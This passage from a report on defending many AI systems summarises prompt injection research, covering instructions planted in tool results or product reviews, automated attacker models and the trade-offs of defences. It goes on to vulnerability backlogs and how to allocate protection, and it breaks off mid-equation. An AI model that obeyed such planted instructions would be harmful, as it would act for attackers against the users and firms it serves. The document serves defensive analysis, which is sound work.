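Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) likewise argue in *SecMLOps*, based on a review of earlier research, that systems as different as medical diagnosis and autonomous driving need security fitted to their own threats. A team with 200 systems that tests a defence successfully on one therefore has reason to try it on others, but can't assume it will work there.

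### Better attackers make old results out of date

Newer models resist prompt injection better than older ones. By autumn 2026, fewer than 1% of the attacks taken from a well-known public competition still worked on recent Gemini models and some versions of Claude. In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) asked whether this meant the problem was solved. They gave seven models 100 invented tasks and planted text in the result of a tool call. An attack succeeded if the model then made an unrelated call with the exact inputs the attacker wanted. In one case, the attack had to make a model that had just booked a tutoring session record a blood pressure reading.

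The automated attacker had up to 320 attempts at each task. When Google's newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, was the attacker, it was also the best defender, resisting in 66% of the tasks. The other six models resisted in 1% to 10%.

Kurakin and colleagues then varied the attacker. The table gives the share of tasks in which each model resisted 150 attempts.

| Defending model | Weaker attacker (Gemini 3.8 Flash) | Stronger attacker (Gemini 4 Argon) |
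|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 70% | 31% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% |

The defending models were the same in both columns. If a firm had tested Gemini 3.8 Flash with the weaker attacker, the result would have greatly overstated the system's security once attackers could use the stronger model, even though nobody had changed the system.

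These rates don't predict how often attacks on real products succeed. The researchers switched off the protections that Google puts around its Gemini models. They also chose harmless goals so that a model could not pass by recognising a dangerous action, which real products may well do. In a smaller test on 80 AgentDojo tasks with those protections on, a weaker attacker still succeeded against Gemini 3.6 Flash in 6 cases within 25 attempts. The research therefore supports David C's argument that prompt injection remains a residual risk, but the gap between Gemini 4 Argon and the other models shows that the size of that risk can vary a great deal.

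### What a defence costs

A defence can also make a system worse at its job. Nasr and colleagues measured how many ordinary AgentDojo tasks an agent completed when nobody was attacking it. These are their results for Gemini 2.5 Pro:

| Defence | Ordinary tasks completed | Adaptive attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 100% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 99% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 95% |
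| PromptGuard | 72% | 94% |
| Model Armor | 59% | 90% |
| MELON | 58% | 89% |
| Protect AI | 39% | 90% |
| PIGuard | 39% | 71% |

The three defences that reduced task completion the least stopped almost no attacks. PIGuard stopped the most, but the agent completed only about half as many tasks, because filters of this kind also remove harmless text that the agent needs. Protect AI reduced task completion just as much and stopped fewer attacks.

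Other defences restrict what the agent may do instead of trying to recognise an attack, and some of these now interfere much less with the agent's work. Ma and colleagues found that one of them, DRIFT, reduced the share of tasks Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. CaMeL, the most effective defence overall, also reduced task completion the most on four of the five models. But Progent and ROPE reduced it by at most 7 percentage points while keeping the attack success rate at or below 11% for every type of request. This is the best evidence so far that an agent can be strongly protected and remain useful.

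This result needs independent confirmation. Four of the six researchers who wrote *AutoDojo* also helped to design ROPE, and their attacker had only six rounds to improve each attack. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) adds that developers of defences outside the model have usually tested them against fixed attacks, the same kind of testing that made earlier defences look so strong.

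Defences for image recognition and similar tasks can also reduce accuracy. Goodfellow notes that training a model to resist altered inputs often makes it slightly less accurate on normal ones. If a shop's fraud model handles a million honest payments a year, and the training raises its false alarm rate by half a percentage point, the shop will wrongly stop another 5,000 payments. For some systems, that would cost more than the attacks.

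Some defences need extra computing, which costs money every day. MELON runs the model a second time to check whether the planted text alone would trigger the same actions. If the shop pays £20,000 a year in model fees for its customer-service agent, a second run of similar length would add almost another £20,000. Data Sentinel sends an extra question to another model before it accepts an input. The shop would pay these costs for each system it protects, however many it had already protected.

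Refused requests are another drawback of defences, and *Gandalf the Red* (Pfister, Volhejn and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to weigh them against security. The researchers work at the AI security firm Lakera, which runs Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a language model into revealing a password. They analysed 279,000 attacks from the game, where getting the password is a clear test of success, together with requests from ordinary users.

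They measure security, *Q*, as the share of attackers who never succeed, and usefulness, *R*, as the share of ordinary users who get through a whole session without a refusal. A developer chooses a weight *λ* between 0 and 1 for usefulness and looks for the defence with the highest value of

*V* = (1 − *λ*) *Q* + *λR*.

Suppose a strict filter stops 95% of attackers but lets only 80% of customers finish, while a mild one stops 85% of attackers and lets 98% of customers finish. For a chatbot that answers questions about products, the shop might set *λ* at 0.5, and the mild filter would score higher, 0.915 to 0.875. For the refund agent, where an attack costs more, the shop might set *λ* at 0.2, and the strict filter would score higher, 0.92 to 0.876. Even if each filter performed identically on both systems, it would be the right choice for only one of them.

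Counting wrongful refusals per session is more realistic than counting them per message. If a filter wrongly blocks 1% of messages and its errors are independent, about 18% of customers who send 20 messages will be refused at least once (1 − 0.99²⁰). Pfister and colleagues also found that defensive instructions in the model's prompt can make its answers worse without causing any refusals. They suggest comparing the length of answers with and without the defence, because this damage wouldn't show up in a count of refusals.

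### Adding one defence to another

If no defence is good enough alone, a team might use several. Pfister and colleagues recommend combining different kinds of defence, and found this effective in their data. The benefit depends on how much the defences overlap. Two filters that each wrongly block 3% of customers will together wrongly block between 3% and 6%. If both miss the same attacks, the shop may turn away more customers without gaining any security. This is a real risk with similar products. Three of the four filters that Nasr and colleagues tested were small language models trained in much the same way, on mixtures of harmless text and known attacks.

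Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks still succeeded when they combined several guards. Their AgentDojo tests included both Llama 3.3 and MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 with extra training against prompt injection. With the PIGuard filter in front, attacks succeeded 61% of the time on the original Llama and 64% on MetaSecAlign. With the Model Armor filter, the rate was 82% on both. The extra training did not lower the success rate with either filter, but it raised the median number of attempts before a success from 45 to 93 with PIGuard and from 22 to 70 with Model Armor.

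A combination of defenses can do worse than one of its parts. MetaSecAlign alone completed 73% of ordinary tasks, and adaptive attacks on it succeeded 96% of the time. With Spotlighting added, it completed 68%, and attacks succeeded 99% of the time. The difference in attack success is only two or three cases out of 80, so it doesn't prove that Spotlighting weakened the model, but the shop would have gained nothing from adding it. A team therefore has to test the combination it intends to use, because it can't work out the result from separate tests of each part.

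### How many hours the testing takes

An invented example shows how quickly this work grows. Suppose the shop has 200 systems and wants to test each one against 5 types of attack. Each system changes 4 times a year, when the team updates its model, prompt, tools or data, and each test takes 8 hours. The yearly total is

200 × 5 × 4 × 8 = 32,000 hours.

A full-time employee has about 1,600 working hours a year after holidays, training and meetings, so the shop would need 20 testers who did nothing else. Since the four numbers are multiplied together, halving any one of them would cut the number of testers to 10, but the shop would have to give up more to halve some than others.

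If the shop's 200 systems follow 40 standard designs, it can test each design once per change, which cuts the total to 6,400 hours, or four testers. But the results from Ma and colleagues suggest that systems shouldn't be grouped by model and filter alone. An agent that carries out precise requests and one that picks its own tasks from a document belong in different groups.

Some attack types don't apply to every system. For example, an outsider can't plant instructions in a sales forecasting system that reads only the shop's internal figures. If three types apply to the average system instead of five, the total falls from 32,000 hours to 19,200. The shop loses no protection by skipping the others, as long as its inventory correctly records what each system reads.

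Testing after only some changes is riskier, because a model update can alter how well a defence works. If the shop rents a model, the supplier decides when to replace it. Kurakin and colleagues' results also suggest that a system needs retesting when attackers get a stronger model, even if the system hasn't changed. Each extra round of tests for all 200 systems would take 8,000 hours, or five testers.

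The hours per test are the easiest to cut, because a program can run most of the attempts. If automation reduced a test from eight hours of a person's time to one, the total would fall to 4,000 hours. But automated attackers still miss some attacks that would succeed. Nasr and colleagues compared people with an automated attacker on 29 scenarios. The program succeeded in 69% of them, while at least one person succeeded in every scenario. The comparison favours people somewhat, because many of them tried each scenario and the program had only one run.

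Good tools are also hard to get. Kurakin and colleagues note that researchers often keep their strongest attack programs private for fear of misuse. A public tool they tried succeeded in only 2 of 80 cases. Ma and colleagues have published theirs, which gives ordinary firms a better starting point. The shop might use one-hour automated tests for 180 systems and keep eight-hour tests for the 20 where an attack would do most harm. That would take 3,600 + 3,200 = 6,800 hours, or a little over four testers.

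### One model behind many systems

An attack that works on one system can often work on another, although defences carry over poorly. Many of the shop's systems may use the same base model, the general-purpose model on which a developer builds an application. They then share its weaknesses, even if different teams wrote the prompts and connected the tools. An attacker may be able to practise on his own account with the same supplier before he attacks the shop. Goodfellow described this problem for face recognition systems, where an attacker can buy a copy of a commercial product, look for a reliable mistake in private, and then use it against the real target. If he can't buy the product, he may be able to build a similar model and find mistakes that work on both.

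Kurakin and colleagues measured how much an attacker gains from earlier successes. When Gemini 4 Argon attacked Gemini 3.8 Flash and started each task without a record of what had worked, the defender resisted 150 attempts in 35% of the tasks. When the attacker could carry a record into later tasks, the figure fell to 5%. The tasks were unrelated, but they all used the same model. Lessons from an older version of Gemini also helped a weaker attacker, reducing Gemini 3.8 Flash's resistance from 91% to 73%.

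One planted text can also reach several users or agents directly. Ma and colleagues looked for single texts that would work whatever the user asked for, because a real attacker rarely knows the request in advance. These texts succeeded in 52.4% of cases against an undefended GPT-4o-mini. If five of the shop's agents read product reviews, an attacker could target all five with one review.

Shared weaknesses change the pattern of losses even when the average stays the same. Suppose 120 of the shop's systems use one model and each has a 5% chance of a successful attack in a given year. If the attacks are independent, the shop can expect about six a year and can deal with them one at a time. If they all depend on a single weakness in the model, the average is still six, but an attacker gets into all 120 systems in about one year out of twenty and into none in the other years. A response team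 large enough to handle six attacks a year would be overwhelmed by 120 at once.

Using models from several suppliers would reduce this risk but probably not remove it, because Kurakin and colleagues found that some automated attacks developed against one model transfer reasonably well to others. The team would also have more combinations of model and defence to test. If it stays with one model, an improvement by the supplier can reach every system that uses it. In Kurakin and colleagues' full test of 320 attempts, moving from Gemini 3.8 Flash to Gemini 4 Argon would have raised resistance from 10% to 66% without any work on the individual applications. The shop would still have to check that its 120 systems and their defences worked with the new model. Testing each system against five attack types, at eight hours per type, would take 4,800 hours, or three testers for a year.

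## Staff, budgets and the growing backlog of unfixed flaws

When a test reveals a flaw, someone has to confirm it, find out who owns the system, fix the flaw and check the fix. Known flaws that nobody has dealt with yet form a backlog. Most evidence on backlogs concerns ordinary software, such as operating systems and web servers. It is relevant to AI because every machine learning system runs on ordinary software, and the same security team is often responsible for both.

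### How a backlog grows

A backlog behaves like a queue. Suppose a team has *B*₀ open flaws, receives *a* new findings a month and closes *f* of them. After *t* months, as long as the queue doesn't run empty, it has

*B*ₜ = *B*₀ + (*a* − *f*) *t*.

If a team starts with no backlog, receives reports of 100 flaws a month and fixes 60, its backlog grows by 40 a month and reaches 480 after a year. If the team fixes flaws in the order they were reported, one reported at that point will wait eight months.

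Doubling the fixes to 120 a month would shrink the backlog by 20 a month and clear it in two years. But if findings also double, to 200 a month, the backlog grows by 80 a month and reaches 1,440 after another year. If the team instead paid contractors to close all 480 flaws at once, the relief would be temporary, because at the original rates of findings and fixes it would have 480 again a year later.

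### How fast new findings arrive

Security teams usually track how many new flaws are found by counting CVEs, the numbered entries in a public catalogue of known software flaws. According to Synack (2026), a security testing company, the catalogue gained 48,244 entries in 2025, 20% more than the year before. Carrier Management (2026) reported that the US National Vulnerability Database had recorded 45,207 flaws in 2026 by late July, nearly as many as in all of 2025. The software company Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in its July update alone.

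Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing how quickly people find flaws and attackers use them. Monthly disclosures rose from 5,045 in January to 10,740 in August, according to Google figures reported in Help Net Security's *The vulnerabilities AI finds are the ones attackers want* (2026). Those that Google rated high-risk rose faster, from 131 to 350, according to ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), but still made up only about 3% of the total.

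Some of this growth could be noise, because the catalogue includes reports from less reliable sources. Epoch AI (2026), a research institute, therefore counted only high- and critical-severity flaws reported by 21 established organisations, including Microsoft, Google and Linux. It found about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The July count was about five times the monthly record before April 2026, when Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that can find and exploit software flaws by itself. Epoch AI considers it almost certain that the rise is partly due to flaws becoming easier to find, but notes that more people may also be looking for them.

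Attackers use very few of these flaws. Google observed attacks on only 0.23% of those disclosed in 2026. However, the number of exploited flaws is rising too, from 127 in all of 2025 to 141 in the first eight months of 2026. Attackers can also be quick. After an AI research agent discovered a flaw in BeyondTrust's remote access software, one group of attackers was using it within four days of the announcement, and five more groups followed within a week. A team could safely leave most of its backlog alone if it knew which few flaws attackers would choose.

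### How much of this concerns AI systems

Google counted more than 1,500 flaws in AI-related software in the first eight months of 2026, compared with fewer than 600 in all of 2025. The monthly rate has roughly quadrupled, while the rate for all software has about doubled. AI-related flaws still made up only about 2.5% of all disclosures in the 2026 period. The 141 exploited flaws were one in every 431 disclosed, which implies the total of about 61,000 used to calculate that share.

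Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-Found Vulnerabilities More Likely to Enable RCE, Google Says* (2026) reports that 782 of the flaws were in agent orchestration frameworks, which developers use to build and connect agents. Another 212 were in serving software, which runs a model and passes requests to it. Nearly a quarter of those 212 involved interfaces that require no login, or errors that let an attacker make a server send requests on the attacker's behalf. An attacker may be able to use such a flaw to copy a model or tie up expensive hardware. Google has so far confirmed attacks on only a handful of the flaws in AI software.

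HackerOne, a platform on which outside researchers report flaws to companies, often for a reward, has seen similar growth. Its chief executive, Kara Sprague, says in Help Net Security's *What human hackers still do better than AI, according to HackerOne's CEO* (2026) that the number of reporting programmes covering AI systems doubled in two years and that valid reports about AI rose by 222%. The average programme therefore received about 60% more valid reports. These are a vendor's figures, and part of the increase may come from researchers paying more attention to AI.

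Neither source is a good measure of the weaknesses that models learn. A CVE normally describes a flaw in a product that many firms may use. If the online shop's refund agent obeys an instruction hidden in a product review, the flaw is in the shop's own system and would not normally get a CVE. Cloud providers also often fix flaws in their services without requesting a CVE.

A prompt injection finding is harder to close than an ordinary software flaw because no update reliably fixes it. It stays in the backlog until the organization restricts what the agent can do or accepts the remaining risk. How quickly a team fixes ordinary software is therefore a poor guide to how quickly it can deal with findings about its models.

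### NIST stops analysing every flaw

NIST, the US standards institute, has had the same queueing problem with its National Vulnerability Database. It adds every new CVE to the database and used to aim to "enrich" each one with details such as a severity score and a list of affected products. Defenders use these details to decide whether a flaw affects them and how urgent it is.

On 15 April 2026, NIST gave up that aim. NIST (2026) explained that submissions had increased by 263% between 2020 and 2025, and that in the first three months of 2026 they were nearly a third higher than in the same period of 2025. Its analysts enriched nearly 42,000 entries in 2025, 45% more than in any earlier year, but that was still about 6,000 fewer than the catalogue gained that year.

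NIST now gives priority to flaws that meet one of three criteria, which Help Net Security's *NIST admits defeat on NVD backlog, will enrich only highest-risk CVEs* sets out:

- The flaw is in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalogue, a list of flaws that attackers have already used, kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA.
- The flaw affects software that the federal government uses.
- The flaw affects software that a US executive order defines as critical. This includes operating systems, web browsers, login systems, and tools for security, remote access and backup.

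Other new flaws still appear in the database, but NIST marks them as lowest priority and sets no date for analysing them. Users can email NIST to ask it to analyse a particular entry, which it will do as resources allow. It has also stopped routinely adding its own severity score when the organisation that submitted the flaw has supplied one. NIST reanalyses a modified entry only if it knows that the change materially affects its earlier analysis.

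NIST acknowledged that it had been unable to clear the backlog, which had been building up since early 2024. It decided to move all unanalysed entries published before 1 March 2026 into a "Not Scheduled" category, and may analyse them later under the new criteria if it has the resources. The backlog contained no flaws from the KEV catalogue, because NIST had always analysed those first.

NIST supplies data that defenders use but does not defend AI systems itself, so its choice of which flaws to prioritize affects security teams indirectly. Agent frameworks and model-serving software are not among the categories of critical software. A flaw in one of them gets priority only if attackers have already used it, the federal government uses the software, or a critical product depends on the software. For other flaws, the shop's team has to rely on the details that the submitter provided, or work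 out for itself whether its refund agent is affected. NIST warns that its criteria may miss some flaws that could do serious damage.

### How quickly organisations repair flaws

Verizon, a telecommunications company, publishes an annual report on data breaches. The 2026 edition measures how more than 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws in the KEV catalogue, which are among the most urgent to repair. As CyberScoop reports, the organisations fully repaired only 26% of these flaws in 2025, down from 38% a year earlier. The median time to fully repair a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

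The typical organisation also had roughly 50% more of these critical flaws to deal with, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Security Stagflation*. The data predate the surge in AI-assisted searches for flaws, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), so organisations were falling behind before AI tools began to add large numbers of new findings.

The security company Qualys gave Verizon more than a billion repair records, which Abbasi (2026) describes for Qualys in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR*. He counts instances, so a flaw on 1,000 laptops counts 1,000 times. The table shows what happened to KEV flaws in the four weeks after CISA listed them. The number repaired in each year and the number open in 2024 are calculated from his other figures.

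| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| All instances | 296 million | 527 million |
| Share still open after 28 days | 27% | 35% |
| Repaired within 28 days | about 216 million | about 343 million |
| Still open after 28 days | about 80 million | 184 million |

Organisations repaired far more instances of flaws in 2025 than in 2024, but the number still open after four weeks more than doubled. The organisations that did best started repairs before CISA listed a flaw. These early repairs rose by 30%, to 63.7 million instances, but their share of the total fell from 16.6% to 12.1%.

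Verizon suggests that the data may show a "speed of light" for repairs, a limit on any process in which people assess each flaw, wait for a maintenance window and approve the change. Abbasi makes the stronger claim that no gradual increase in staff or tools can close the gap, but his figures don't support it. Repairs within 28 days rose by about 59% in a year, so capacity did grow, but more slowly than the number of instances, which rose by 78%. Qualys also sells the kind of automated repair that Abbasi recommends.

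Other security companies report that repairs are getting faster. Among Synack's customers, the average repair time fell from 63 days in 2024 to 38 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's *AI shrinks vulnerability exploitation window to hours* (2026). These customers pay for regular testing, so they may be better organised than most. The average also leaves out unrepaired flaws. Suppose a team receives 100 findings a month, repairs the 60 easiest within a week and never repairs the other 40. Its average repair time is under a week, but its backlog grows by 480 a year.

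Aggarwal and Singh analysed HackerOne reports from the twelve months to March 2026 in *Finding Fast, Fixing Slow*. Submissions rose by about 76% and the average repair time fell by about 80%, but companies resolved 46% fewer flaws a month. The share of critical flaws they resolved fell from over 83% to under 40%, and the number of open critical flaws grew about 25-fold. In September 2026, Sprague reported in *AI floods security teams with findings* that repair times had roughly halved while open critical flaws had grown nearly 29-fold.

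Both multiples come from HackerOne, which sells services for dealing with backlogs. They also depend heavily on where the count starts. If companies receive 100 critical reports a month and resolve 83 of them, a count that starts at zero reaches 17 open flaws after one month and 204 after twelve. The backlog has grown twelvefold, although the companies still resolve the same share of reports.

Critical reports on HackerOne peaked in March 2026, the last month of the analysis, so companies had little time to resolve them before the count ended. If HackerOne grouped repair times by the month of the report, the latest months could include only quick repairs, which would lower the average. The fall in the number of flaws resolved each month is stronger evidence than the average repair time, provided that HackerOne counted each repair in the month when it happened. A 25-fold or 29-fold increase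 does not show what a typical company experienced.

### What the backlog means for staff and budgets

A team can also use the queue arithmetic to work out how many people it needs. In an invented example, each repair takes 10 hours and an employee works about 133 hours a month. The team that receives 100 findings a month and fixes 60 needs three more people to keep its backlog from growing, and more to reduce it. If findings double to 200, it needs ten or eleven more people to keep the backlog steady. At £60,000 a person, the extra cost rises from £180,000 a year to about £630,000.

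Staff also have to check reports before anyone can start a repair. Rice, in *The Vulnerability Apocalypse Is a Remediation Crisis*, writes that HackerOne received 46,947 submissions in March 2026 and that about 25% were valid. Someone had to examine and reject the other 35,000 or so. If the shop received 100 reports a month, with the same share valid, and spent two hours on each, it would need one and a half employees to check them, and three-quarters of their time would go to invalid reports.

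ProjectDiscovery (2026), which makes security testing tools, surveyed 200 security practitioners and managers in North America and Western Europe, most of them at companies with 1,001 to 5,000 employees. Two-thirds spent more than half their time checking findings by hand. About 60% said it was getting harder to keep up with the amount of new code, while 40% said they were keeping up well. All said their developers had delivered more over the previous year, and 49% attributed most or all of the increase to AI coding tools. The survey is only rough evidence, because respondents estimated their own time and the company sells a remedy, but it suggests that hiring more people to look for flaws would do little for many of these teams.

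Some projects have responded by closing their reporting programmes. The Center for Internet Security cites the data-transfer tool cURL and HackerOne's Internet Bug Bounty. Closing a programme leaves staff with fewer reports to read, but it does not fix the flaws in the software.

Meanwhile, companies are spending more on finding flaws. Sprague told Help Net Security that payments to researchers on HackerOne were 26% higher in the first half of 2026 than a year earlier. In a HackerOne survey, 85% of researchers said they were building their AI skills. A company benefits from these skills only if it has enough staff to deal with the flaws researchers find.

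Demand for specialists in AI security is also growing. Synack reports that tests of AI systems and language models on its platform rose by 120% in 2025. The percentage doesn't show how many tests there were, but each one creates work for people who understand attacks on models, and few practitioners have that training.

Smaller firms probably have the tightest budgets. Koch writes in *Agentic AI and the Industrialization of Cyber Offense* (2026) that small and medium-sized companies often lack dedicated cloud security staff, round-the-clock monitoring and a mature process for managing flaws. His paper draws on other organisations' reports and does not count the firms in this position. Larger firms usually have better tools but more systems to look after. Stephen Boyer, co-founder of the security company Bitsight, says in IT Brew's *How cybersecurity pros can handle a tide of AI-discovered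 vulnerabilities* that security staff "will not and cannot get to everything".

### Whether AI can clear the backlog

AI tools can write repairs as well as find flaws, so the backlog might be temporary. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) provides the most detailed first-hand evidence. This project update describes how Anthropic and about 50 partners used Mythos Preview to search important software for flaws. In the first month, the partners found more than ten thousand that they rated high or critical.

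Anthropic also searched more than 1,000 open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and use. By 22 May, the model had reported 23,019 suspected flaws and estimated that 6,202 were high or critical in severity. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those 6,202 and found that 1,587 were real and 1,094 were high or critical.

Repairs lagged behind reports. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to software maintainers, who had fixed 75 of them. Serious flaws took two weeks to patch on average, and some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. Anthropic gave three reasons for the low number of repairs: most reports were still within the 90 days that developers normally get before a flaw becomes public, some repairs may have gone unnoticed, and the maintainers were overloaded. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic's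 Project Glasswing Update*, found the low number suspicious and criticised Anthropic for not releasing the details.

By September, more data were available, and *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) compared Anthropic's claims with the company's public list of reported flaws. Garrity works at VulnCheck, which sells data for deciding which flaws to fix first. He counted 26,153 findings, of which the list marked 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 fixed, which is still less than 2% of the findings.

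The 90-day period no longer explains much of the gap. Anthropic had sent maintainers at least 1,129 reports by 22 May, so the 90 days for those reports had passed by September. Even if all 421 repairs came from those reports, maintainers had fixed no more than about 37% of them by then. Some repairs may be missing from the count.

Some of the findings may not need fixing. Anthropic's list had more withdrawn findings (245) than fixed ones. Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. In cURL, the model reported five flaws, and the maintainer confirmed one. People therefore have to spend time checking these reports even when the model finds real flaws.

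Companies that search their own code have done much better:

| Search | Flaws found | Flaws fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic in open-source software, to May 2026 | 23,019 suspected, of which it reported 530 serious ones | 75 of the 530 |
| The same search, to September 2026 | 26,153 suspected | 202 or 421 |
| Mozilla in its Firefox 150 browser | 271 | 271 |
| Companies using Claude Security, first three weeks | Not given | Over 2,100 |

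Claude Security searches a company's code and suggests repairs. Anthropic says repairs were faster with it largely because companies were fixing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers who receive reports from outside. Mozilla also controls its own code. These results show that AI can help a well-staffed owner repair many flaws quickly. They don't show that the owners' backlogs shrank, because the count of 2,100 repairs comes without a count of flaws found.

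When a developer fixes a flaw, it creates work for everyone who uses the software. Oracle patched 1,449 flaws in July, which gave its customers a large update to install. Daniel Bechenea of the testing company Pentest-Tools says in ITPro's *Why patching velocity matters as Claude Mythos supercharges vulnerability discovery* that faster repairs by suppliers do not make their customers any faster at installing them. A customer may have to test an update first, because a faulty one could stop its business. AI can help with some of this work, for example by matching updates to the machines that need them or by writing tests, but somebody still has to decide when to interrupt a running system.

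AI can shrink a backlog only if it speeds up the whole process from report to installation more than it speeds up discovery. In the earlier example, if AI doubles the findings from 100 to 200 a month, the team has to more than triple its repairs, from 60 to over 200, to shrink the backlog. HackerOne's figures and Anthropic's open-source search suggest that AI has so far sped up discovery more than the steps that follow it.

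The number of new findings could eventually fall, because old software contains a limited number of flaws and each repair permanently removes one. Anthropic also expects that developers will eventually use such models to catch flaws before they release software, which would reduce new findings further. Google's count rose only from 10,477 in July to 10,740 in August, but one month of slow growth does not establish that the surge is ending, and Google expects discovery to keep rising in the short to medium term. Developers are also writing more code with AI, which gives them more to check.

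Even if AI cleared every flaw in ordinary software from the backlog, findings about prompt injection and other learned weaknesses would remain.

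## How to divide limited protection among many targets

A team with more systems than it can defend has to decide how much protection each one gets, and some may get none. Protecting only some systems can still be worthwhile, because attacks take resources and losses vary in size. A common saying in security is that the defender has to succeed everywhere, while the attacker has to succeed only once. The mathematics behind it is sound, but it ignores both of these facts, which makes it seem that a single unprotected system would undo all the work on the others.

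### Why attackers seem to have the advantage

In *Why Information Security is Hard*, the computer scientist Ross Anderson (2001) gave the best-known calculation illustrating the saying. He imagined a program with a million bugs, each of which would take a tester a billion hours on average to find. Paddy, the attacker, has a day job and tests for 1,000 hours a year. Brian, the defender, has the source code, a large staff and help from allied governments, which together give him 10 million hours of testing a year.

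If a program has *N* bugs and each takes *M* hours to find on average, then *h* hours of testing reveal about *Nh*/*M* of them, as long as *h* is much smaller than *M*. In Anderson's example, the program has a million bugs. Paddy, the attacker, finds one in a year, while Brian, the defender, does 10,000 times as much testing and finds 10,000. The chance that Brian has found Paddy's bug is only 1%, so Paddy still has a 99% chance of a way in. (Anderson's text gives 100,000 bugs and 10%, but his inputs yield the lower figures.)

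Faster testing on both sides would not help Brian. If AI tools gave each of them 100 times as many testing hours, Brian would find about 63% of the bugs, but Paddy would find about 100, and Brian would almost certainly have missed some of those. The more promising solutions Anderson offers reduce the number of bugs. A single change to the programming tools may remove a whole group of bugs, or developers may keep the critical part of a system small enough to check completely.

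The calculation assumes that all bugs are equally hard to find and that the two sides search independently. If some bugs are much easier to find, both sides will tend to find the same ones first, and Brian's repairs will matter more. *Economics* (2020), a chapter of Anderson's textbook *Security Engineering*, cites Ozment and Schechter's finding that the rate of newly disclosed flaws in the core of the OpenBSD operating system fell over six years.

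Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, work out when a defender of an AI system can catch up completely. Suppose there are *N* possible attacks, and each round of testing has at least a chance *ε* of finding any attack that still works. If every repair is effective and no later update undoes it, the probability that any attack still works after *t* rounds is at most

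*N*(1 − *ε*)ᵗ.

With 1,000 possible attacks and a 5% chance of finding each one per round, it takes 225 rounds to bring the probability that any attack remains unfound below 1%. At one round a week, that is more than four years. The calculation also assumes that fixes last and no new attacks appear, and these conditions are hard to meet. Retraining a model can reopen old weaknesses, and if the system keeps accepting longer inputs, new attacks keep becoming possible. The defender may then eventually stop each particular attack while some other attack always still works.

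The Cloud Security Alliance's *Core Collapse* (2026) restates the saying for AI and describes the chance of a breach as an "OR of ANDs". An attacker needs only one route to work (OR), but every step on that route has to succeed (AND). Suppose the online shop's refund agent can be attacked by ten independent routes, each with four steps that succeed half the time. Each route works with probability 0.5⁴, or about 6%, and the chance that at least one of the ten works is 48%. If the shop halves the attacker's chance of success at one step on each route, the chance of a breach falls to 27%. This prevents a good part of the expected damage without making any step completely safe.

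### Attackers have limited effort too

Florêncio and Herley (2011), in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?*, explain why most internet users aren't victims every year, even though they have weaknesses that an attacker could exploit. An attacker who targets millions of people has to make a profit on average, counting the attempts that fail. Knowing the name of someone's dog may occasionally open a bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth.

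*Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) argues that two billion users can't each face a persistent personal attacker, because there are nowhere near two billion attackers. Even if there were two million, each would have 1,000 users to attack. A criminal who wants money will continue only if his average gain exceeds his average cost, including the cost of failed attacks and of turning stolen access into cash. Getting the cash can be the hardest part, because banks can reverse most fraudulent transfers. Thieves therefore need helpers to pass the money on before the bank notices, and each helper is useful only once or twice.

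Attackers can send mass phishing emails to everybody, but for attacks that need work on each victim, they need a way to pick good targets. If one person in 10,000 is worth attacking, and an attacker needs one attack in 20 to make a profit, he has to find a sign that is about 500 times as common among profitable targets as among other people. For comparison, Herley cites figures showing that mammograms are positive about 14 times as often in women with cancer as in women without it. An attacker whose test isn't much better than a mammogram will leave most vulnerable people alone.

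This argument is a good reply to the claim that imperfect protection is worthless, but it is less reassuring for the shop than for a private individual. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that targeted attackers need victims whose value is visible and well above average. An agent that pays refunds through a public chat window meets both conditions. The argument also covers only attackers who want money, and a government or a saboteur may accept a financial loss.

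Herley counts any attack that needs effort on each target as hard to scale, but language models can now do some of that work. Kurakin and colleagues and Ma and colleagues both built automated attackers that rewrite their text until it works on a particular agent. Attacks that took too much work to be profitable in 2011 may therefore be profitable today. The blog post *The worst truism in information security* also rejects the saying, but it warns that a team that plans for amateurs and meets a foreign intelligence service will do badly, and it recommends erring on the side of caution.

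### A game with four systems

If attackers choose their targets, the defender can plan for that choice. Researchers often model this as a Stackelberg game, in which the defender commits to a plan first, and the attacker sees it and picks the best response. Assuming that the attacker sees the plan is cautious, since real attackers know less.

Suppose the shop has four systems. The damage from a successful attack would be 10 for the refund agent, 6 for an assistant that searches customer records, 3 for the sales forecasts and 1 for a tool that writes product descriptions. The team has one unit of protection, which it can divide among them in any proportion. A system that gets a share *x* of the unit stops a fraction *x* of attacks, so an attack on it does expected damage of *v*(1 − *x*), where *v* is the damage from a successful attack. The attacker chooses the system with the highest expected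 damage.

The team therefore wants to make the highest of the four numbers as small as possible. Call that number *W*. To keep the expected damage on a system down to *W*, the team has to give it a share of

*x* = 1 − *W*/*v*,

or nothing if *v* is already below *W*. If the two most valuable systems share the whole unit, then

(1 − *W*/10) + (1 − *W*/6) = 1,

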